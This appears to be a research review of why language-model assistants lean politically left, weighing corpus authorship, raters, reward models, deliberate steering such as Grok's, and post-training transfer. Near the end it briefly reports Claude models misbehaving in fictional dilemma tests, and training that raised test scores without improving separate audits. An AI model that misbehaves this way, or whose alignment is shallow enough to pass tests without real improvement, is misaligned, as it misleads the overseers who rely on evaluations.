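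A reader of the results raised another possibility, subliminal learning, in which one model picks up traits from another model's output through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the excerpts in imitation of Trump, and both it and the model trained on them come from OpenAI. Repeating the experiment with rewrites by another company's model would help rule this out.

If style alone can change a model's politics, a developer could remove every political document from a corpus and still pass on a political slant. Quality filters that favour pages written like Wikipedia might pass on such a slant unintentionally. The researcher suggests that post-training could do the same if raters prefer a style that models associate with left-wing authors.

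That second step needs its own evidence. Trump's style is distinctive and identifies one man with well-known politics, whereas many people with varied opinions write clear, polite prose, so the effect of that prose should be weaker. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could measure this effect by rewriting the same essay in the styles of a professor, a tabloid columnist and a company lawyer, training a model on each version, and comparing the models.

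### Reweighting text by author

Survey researchers correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. A developer could in principle do the same with authors. In the earlier worked example, the most open tenth of the population wrote 22 percent of the text and the least open tenth wrote about 3 percent. To make each group's text count for a tenth of the total, the developer would multiply the weight of the most open group's text by 0.45 and the weight of the least open group's text by 3.3. The developer could then measure how much the imbalance in openness affects a model by training one model with these weights and another without them.

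To calculate the weights, the developer needs to know each author's openness. Web corpora typically record a page's text and perhaps its address, but not its author's personality scores, and many pages have no named author. Much of the text was also written by organisations, such as insurance companies, which don't have personality scores.

A program could estimate writers' openness from their text, but errors in the estimates would make the correction much less effective. Suppose the estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with writers' questionnaire scores. The program would detect only 40 percent of the writers' excess openness, and correcting for it would remove only 40 percent of the detected amount, or 16 percent of the total. The other 84 percent would remain, even though the program's estimates would appear perfectly balanced.

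The program might also mistake subject or style for personality. If it rated pages about art as more open, reweighting would reduce the text about art, and that reduction could explain any change in the model's politics.

Reweighting has another weakness, even with accurate scores. Among people with low openness, those who write a great deal may differ from those who never write, perhaps by being angrier or more interested in politics. Giving the writers' text 3.3 times the weight would increase its influence without adding the views of people who never write.

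### A direct test of openness

The most direct test of whether openness matters is to train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text by authors who scored high or low on an openness questionnaire. Training them from scratch is unrealistic, because a corpus the size of talkie's would need about 200,000 authors even if each supplied a million words. But the experiment could start from an existing base model, as the one on Chinese state media did. That experiment found a clear effect after 6,400 documents.

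Researchers could ask about 6,400 people who have written online to complete the questionnaire and share ten of their posts. The highest-scoring tenth and the lowest-scoring tenth would each supply about 6,400 posts. Posts from before November 2022 would be best, because chatbots may have helped to write later ones. Adults' personalities change slowly enough that a questionnaire completed now would still be informative about the person who wrote those posts. The researchers would also need to match the two collections for subject, length and type of site, and the two groups of writers for age and education.

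Even then, a difference in the models' politics would be ambiguous, because more open authors are also somewhat more liberal. The researchers could deal with this by dividing the authors into four groups, according to whether they are liberal or conservative and whether their openness is high or low. If only the authors' politics matter, text by the two conservative groups should produce models with the same politics. If models associate a curious manner with liberal opinions, text by conservatives with high openness should produce the more liberal of the two models, just as the rewritten essay on evolution produced a more authoritarian model.

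This design would need more volunteers, because conservatives with very high openness are less common than liberals. It would also need more text than the Chinese experiment did, because political opinions are seldom as plain in ordinary posts as in a government script.

The expected effect of openness is small. With a correlation of 0.18 between openness and political views, about 63 percent of the most open tenth of the population would take the liberal side of a question that divides the public evenly, compared with 37 percent of the least open tenth. If the population were divided into a more open half and a less open half, the figures would be 56 and 44 percent. Training a large base model on their text would shift its answers by some fraction of these differences. The researchers would have to train several copies of each model to separate the effect from chance, and record the probability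 of each answer, not only which answer was most likely.

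## The rival explanation: values added after pretraining

The rival explanation is that a chatbot gets its values mostly from the people who turn it into an assistant. Those who rate its answers may prefer ones that match their own opinions. Raters, or the AI systems that replace them, follow written guidelines on what counts as a good answer. A company can also deliberately steer its model's politics.

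Premise 6 of the argument about writers is that post-training does not remove their views. The obvious test is to compare a model before and after post-training. But if the model shifts to the left, post-training may have added liberal views, or it may have brought out views that the base model had learned from its corpus but seldom expressed clearly.

### Early comparisons of base models and assistants

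The most cited comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. It then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 means an identical spread of opinion.

| Political group | davinci, a base model | text-davinci-003, an assistant | Difference |
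|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and about equally close to liberals and conservatives. The other base models were closer to conservatives than to liberals, but by 0.014 at most, so the common summary that base models were conservative overstates a small difference. The assistant was closest to liberals and to people earning over $100,000, whereas davinci was closest to people earning under $30,000.

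The assistant's answers were nevertheless further than the base model's from those of every political group, including liberals. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and no group of people is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the group's full range of answers, it was close to liberals and moderates. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99 percent. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

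Raters are a plausible cause. The groups whose opinions OpenAI's assistants matched best resembled the workers OpenAI said it had hired, who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none of these workers were over 65, and the assistants matched the opinions of people over 65 poorly. But the base models, which raters had not yet influenced, also matched that age group poorly. AI21 Labs' assistant stayed close to its base models' pattern after training on human feedback, so such training does not always move a model towards liberals' opinions.

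Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 assistants, ten times each. On the political compass, the assistants averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale, where −10 is the left or liberal extreme. Only the Nolan Test placed most of them in the centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, about where random answers would have put them.

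An older experiment, by Perez and colleagues in 2022, tested models with different amounts of training on human feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* explains that they had a model write large sets of statements typical of various outlooks, then asked other models whether they agreed. More of this training made models agree more with both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for the liberal ones.

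The same training moved models towards Buddhism. Raters were probably not rewarding Buddhism itself. The essay suggests that they rewarded niceness and helpfulness, and that the model learned to answer as a nice, helpful person would, drawing on stereotypes about which people are nice. If so, the raters chose the character, but its religion and politics came from associations in the training text. The experiment supports the rival explanation less than it first seems to, because the writers' influence could be just as necessary as the raters'.

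### How noise can hide a lean

These early results seem to conflict with the audit of training corpora, in which the base model of Olmo 3, released in 2025, already leaned the same way as its assistant versions. Much of the conflict could arise because it is hard to get a base model to answer a question at all.

On average, 42 percent of the base models' replies in Rozado's experiment were invalid, so Rozado repeated each question up to ten times until the model gave a reply that GPT-3.5 could match to one of the allowed answers. If the attempts were independent, all ten would fail for about one question in 6,000, so nearly every question ended up with an answer. But many of those answers meant little. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with GPT-3.5's classification 56 percent of the time, which is 41 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

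Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 41 percent of the recorded answers reflected a real lean and the rest were random. A base model that leaned as far left on economics as the assistants did would then score −1.5 instead of −3.69. If half of that 41 percent were also random, the model would score about −0.8, which is hard to distinguish from neutral. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive. He also says that a lean from pretraining might emerge only after further training, even if that training is politically neutral.

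Santurkar and colleagues avoided the problem of interpreting rambling replies by reading the probabilities directly, but their measure can make a model that is only guessing look moderate. For example, suppose a base model guesses and gives each of four ordered answers a probability of 25 percent, while moderates split 20–30–30–20, liberals 60–25–10–5 and conservatives 5–10–25–60. The model's similarity would be 0.97 to moderates and 0.70 to each of the other groups. In the study, davinci was closest to moderates and equally far from each side, as we would expect from a model that guesses a lot. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their tests with the answers in different orders, which guards against a bias toward the first option but not against equal guessing across all the options.

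Random answers can hide a political lean, but they are unlikely to produce the same lean on eight issues. A habit of agreeing would not produce it either, since leaning left meant opposing half of the policies. The result for Olmo 3 therefore deserves more weight than older tests that found no lean. It is less clear that Olmo 3 learned its views from human writers, because recent web text includes the output of earlier chatbots.

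Similar pretraining text or similar post-training could explain why assistants from different companies share political leanings. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found a left-leaning position in every model it tested and suggests that they all draw on similar, politically tilted text. But companies also use similar post-training methods. Rozado considers whether other developers trained their assistants on ChatGPT's output and so copied its politics, though he doubts that all of them used enough of that output to fully explain the similarity.

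### A left lean from training on facts

If post-training can bring out a political lean that it did not add, training a model on politically neutral material should sometimes make it more partisan. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT came close to testing this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They studied reward models, which score an assistant's possible answers during post-training. The assistant learns to produce high-scoring answers, so it can pick up a slant from the reward model.

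They first tested three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences. For the test, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, matched as closely as possible in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

That result fits the idea that raters pass on their politics. Fulay and colleagues then removed the raters and trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts and falsehoods, including one on science, one from Wikipedia and one of very obvious facts. They trained base models of three sizes on each collection, and 11 of the 12 resulting models favoured the left-leaning statements. The larger models usually did so more strongly.

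The collections contained little political content, at most about 2 percent, and the researchers had removed what they found. They also tested whether a simple program that learned only short word patterns would acquire the same slant, which would suggest that the slant came from differences in wording, such as more words like "not" in the false statements. The program did so with the obvious facts but not with the other three collections. Fulay and colleagues do not explain the cause.

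In the reward models trained on facts, the left-leaning slant was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, the same models favoured the right-leaning statements. This pattern doesn't fit one possible cause of the slant, that the left is right about more things. If that were the cause, the slant should have been greatest where the evidence is clearest, and whether unions deserve more power is not a simple factual question.

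Another possible cause is the base models, which were Pythia models trained on the Pile, a corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. If careful, accurate text in the Pile also tends to lean left, a model that learns to reward accuracy could also learn to reward left-leaning politics. The same kind of inference from one trait to another could make an educated-sounding assistant liberal. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with base models trained on corpora with different politics and checking whether the same facts produced different slants.

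The test statements also need checking. GPT-3.5 wrote them for both sides. If it argued the left-leaning side more skilfully or with fewer exaggerations, a reward model trained on truthfulness data could score that side higher even if the model had no political slant.

### Whether helpful, honest and harmless means left-wing

Many companies train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model successfully trained towards these goals must lean left. Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are progressive concerns. Honesty means accepting the evidence on matters such as climate change and vaccines, and people on the far right reject that evidence more often. The companies' guidelines do not include honouring loyalty, authority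 or sanctity, which conservatives value more than progressives do.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against making models safe. He also disputes the argument about writers, because he thinks the lean seems to enter during post-training and does not simply come from web text. He relies partly on Rozado for this claim, but Rozado's experiment could not settle the question.

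The honesty explanation is persuasive for some questions. A model that gave equal weight to the claim that vaccines don't work would be more neutral between political camps but less truthful. But honesty doesn't always favour the same side. Most economists doubt that rent control makes housing more affordable overall, so an honest answer about it will often disappoint the left.

Harmlessness is a weaker basis for the conclusion, because people disagree about what is harmful and who counts as a victim. An opponent of abortion believes that it kills a child, and an opponent of gun control may believe that it leaves families defenceless. A rule against harm favours the liberal side of these disputes only if someone has already decided that side is right. Such a rule is even less useful for deciding how high taxes should be.

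According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Perez and colleagues seem to have rewarded their models for helpfulness, including honesty, but not for harmlessness. The models still moved to the left, so harmlessness training is evidently not required for that shift.

Hagendorff's comparison with conservative values also undermines the claim that the political lean is inevitable. He notes that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and that developers don't consider these values. If so, the lean comes from the values companies chose to write down. A company could add respect for tradition to its guidelines without abandoning honesty.

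Treating the two sides more evenly also doesn't seem to require a less helpful model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored the answers separately for equally fair framing and for helpfulness. Training Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, on roughly 500 prompts for each goal raised the framing score from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and the helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. This removes part of the supposed conflict but does not fully refute Hagendorff, because a model can treat opposing requests evenly and still lean left when asked for its own view.

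### Informed opinion as the cause

Some people who accept that models lean left attribute the lean to knowledge. They argue that people who learn more about a subject tend to reach left-leaning conclusions, and that a model trained on text about nearly every subject reaches them too. On this view, the writers' personalities and the raters' politics matter little.

The effect of model size fits this view, since larger models know more. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a person's answers with the positions of political parties. The models matched left-leaning parties best, and the larger models matched them most closely. But the corpus or post-training could also explain this effect, just as they could explain the moral judgements that Kirgis collected.

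Economics is a better test, because on some questions experts are to the right of the public. Economists generally support free trade more, and rent control less, than other people do. A model that followed informed opinion should therefore be socially liberal but often friendly to markets. The assistants Rozado tested leaned left on economics nearly as much as on social questions, and Antipov found more recent ones sceptical of markets. These results are closer to the politics of journalists and professors in general than to the opinions of economists. One exception is that Fulay and colleagues' reward models scored right-leaning statements on taxes higher than left-leaning ones.

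Knowledge also poorly explains models' answers about values. Models differ from most of the world's people on how important God should be in a person's life, and from most Americans on questions like whether loyalty to a friend should outweigh honesty, but no amount of information settles these questions.

Researchers could separate knowledge from education by adding a knowledge quiz to an opinion survey. They would compare well-informed and poorly informed people with the same education, income and type of home town, and see which group the models' answers resemble. If the answers resemble those of well-informed people at every level of education, knowledge probably matters. If they resemble those of graduates regardless of quiz score, the models are more likely reflecting the outlook of a social class.

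Even if knowledge were the cause, part of the argument about writers would still hold. People who know a lot about a subject are more likely to write about it, and quality filters favour educational pages. Writers would then be unrepresentative because of what they know, and the argument would no longer depend on the premise about openness.

### Deliberate steering

Companies have publicly stated at least some of their political aims, and most of those aims are to move models away from the left. Describing its recent Llama models, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that its goal was to remove bias (quoted in Hagendorff). Elon Musk's xAI presented Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative to other chatbots.

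In an online discussion of hiring bias in language models, one AI researcher guessed that when developers deliberately change a model's politics, they mostly push it away from the left, because models are "pretty woke" by default and companies have been criticized for it. The researcher offered no data, said all of this might be wrong, and asked that nobody cite the comment as strong evidence about what Anthropic does. Another participant disagreed, arguing that companies have a strong incentive to stop models from saying anything very right-wing, and that models lean too far left for imitation of educated people to explain it.

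Both could be partly right. A company might train its model hard against offensive statements, which moves it left, and later make smaller corrections in the other direction. If the corrections have had any effect, today's assistants lean less far left than they would without them.

xAI's Grok is the best-known case of deliberate steering, and its results are mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which American users judged models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of them, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. In *AI's Political Architecture*, a researcher who studied Americans' perceptions of AI bias reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer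 2025.

Later results place Grok closer to the centre. Capital Gains cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which Grok's answers to open-ended questions leaned left only slightly more often than right, while OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models gave more progressive answers than neutral and conservative ones combined. The Economist's survey also found Grok more traditional than other models. These studies used different questions and versions, so they don't reliably show how Grok changed, but they do suggest that a company can miss its stated aim at first and later come closer to it.

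Two versions of Grok also had the highest and lowest average scores among the seven leading models that Phan and colleagues tested. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5 percent across even framing and helpfulness, and Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4 percent. The scores don't show which side Grok 4.3 favoured, but xAI made both models, so the gap is hard to attribute to who writes on the web.

Steering can also go badly wrong. Krugman recalls in *The Road to MechaHitler* that Grok began producing antisemitic propaganda after Musk's changes. The persona account of post-training may explain why. The writers in a model's corpus who reject political correctness include both thoughtful conservatives and bigots, and training the model to reject it may not distinguish clearly between them. The company would then be choosing among voices in the corpus without fully controlling what else the model picks up from them.

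### Vance's charge against developers

The rival explanation has become a political accusation. On 1 December 2026, the American vice president, JD Vance, told an audience at Samford University in Alabama that the people behind nearly all the leading models hold very secular and very progressive views, though he said Elon Musk might be an exception. He predicted that without accountability they would embed their worldview in every answer, according to *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (webindia123, 2026). *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) presents his remarks as a warning about free speech.

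As an example, Vance said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of news coverage, notes that outlets repeated the claim without further detail. Even if the claim is accurate, a refusal to label people by race could come from a rule about discrimination or privacy rather than from a programmer's politics. Vance also called on Congress to legislate free-speech protections for the age of AI.

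Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had exempted the one developer who has been "caught doing it". Democrats are also concerned about developers' influence. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes their growing worry about technology companies aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

Vance was right that most models give secular and progressive answers, but this does not show that developers put their own views into them. Models from Chinese companies give similar answers, although their developers are not San Francisco progressives. Users also saw a strong left slant in xAI's models, despite its owner's politics. So developers' own opinions seem neither necessary nor sufficient to produce the lean.

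A milder version of the charge, that developers unintentionally preserve or add to a slant from the corpus, is harder to dismiss. Developers who share an outlook may write guidelines that seem neutral to them, or miss a slant that a more varied staff would have caught. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this happens, because it depends on internal decisions about what to test and correct.

### How far post-training reaches

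A small amount of extra training can change a model's politics a great deal. Rozado trained one version of GPT-3.5 on about 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text and another on about 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, tiny amounts compared with the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus. Each collection mixed magazine articles and book excerpts with answers written by GPT-3.5. Each version moved in the expected direction on the political tests. A company could evidently train an assistant to score as conservative on a questionnaire if it wanted to.

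It is harder to change what a model does in situations that the training did not cover, but Phan and colleagues found some transfer. Before their training, Qwen3-14B's choices implied that it valued the lives of every non-white group less than the lives of white people. Afterwards the implied values were much closer to equal, although the training was about treating political topics evenly. The differences also shrank for religions, political orientations and public figures.

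Anthropic's experience has been mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Their misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

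The two statements are compatible if transfer depends on what the training contains. Reasons and principles apply to many situations, but a set of correct answers may teach a model little beyond those answers. If a company corrects its assistant on well-known controversies, the assistant's views on other subjects may therefore stay the same. It could be careful about abortion and gun control and still show a slant in a short story about a landlord, or in which objections to a planning proposal it mentions first.

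*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides some evidence of such a gap inside a model. Tam compared the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on human feedback, and concludes that the training produced shallow alignment and left the model's partisan structure intact. A model needs some representation of party politics to understand the news, so finding one after training does not prove that it affects neutral-sounding answers. But that representation would make it easier for a prompt or further training to bring partisan answers back.

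Premise 6 is therefore most plausible for subjects that developers have not specifically trained the model on. Waight and colleagues' version of Llama 2 stayed more favourable to the Chinese government after post-training that did not address politics. Minder and colleagues' models also kept different priorities after identical post-training. On subjects that a company has trained a model on heavily, the writers' views may have little influence on the model's usual answer.

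An experiment with four assistants could measure both influences. Researchers would train one base model on a left-leaning corpus and an otherwise identical one on a right-leaning corpus. They would then post-train two copies of each, one with political guidelines and ratings and the other only on neutral tasks such as cookery and arithmetic. If the guidelines matter most, the two assistants trained with them should agree despite their different corpora. If the corpus matters most, each assistant should resemble the other one built on the same base model. If neutral post-training brings out what a base model has learned, the two assistants trained only on neutral tasks should disagree about politics more clearly than their base models did.
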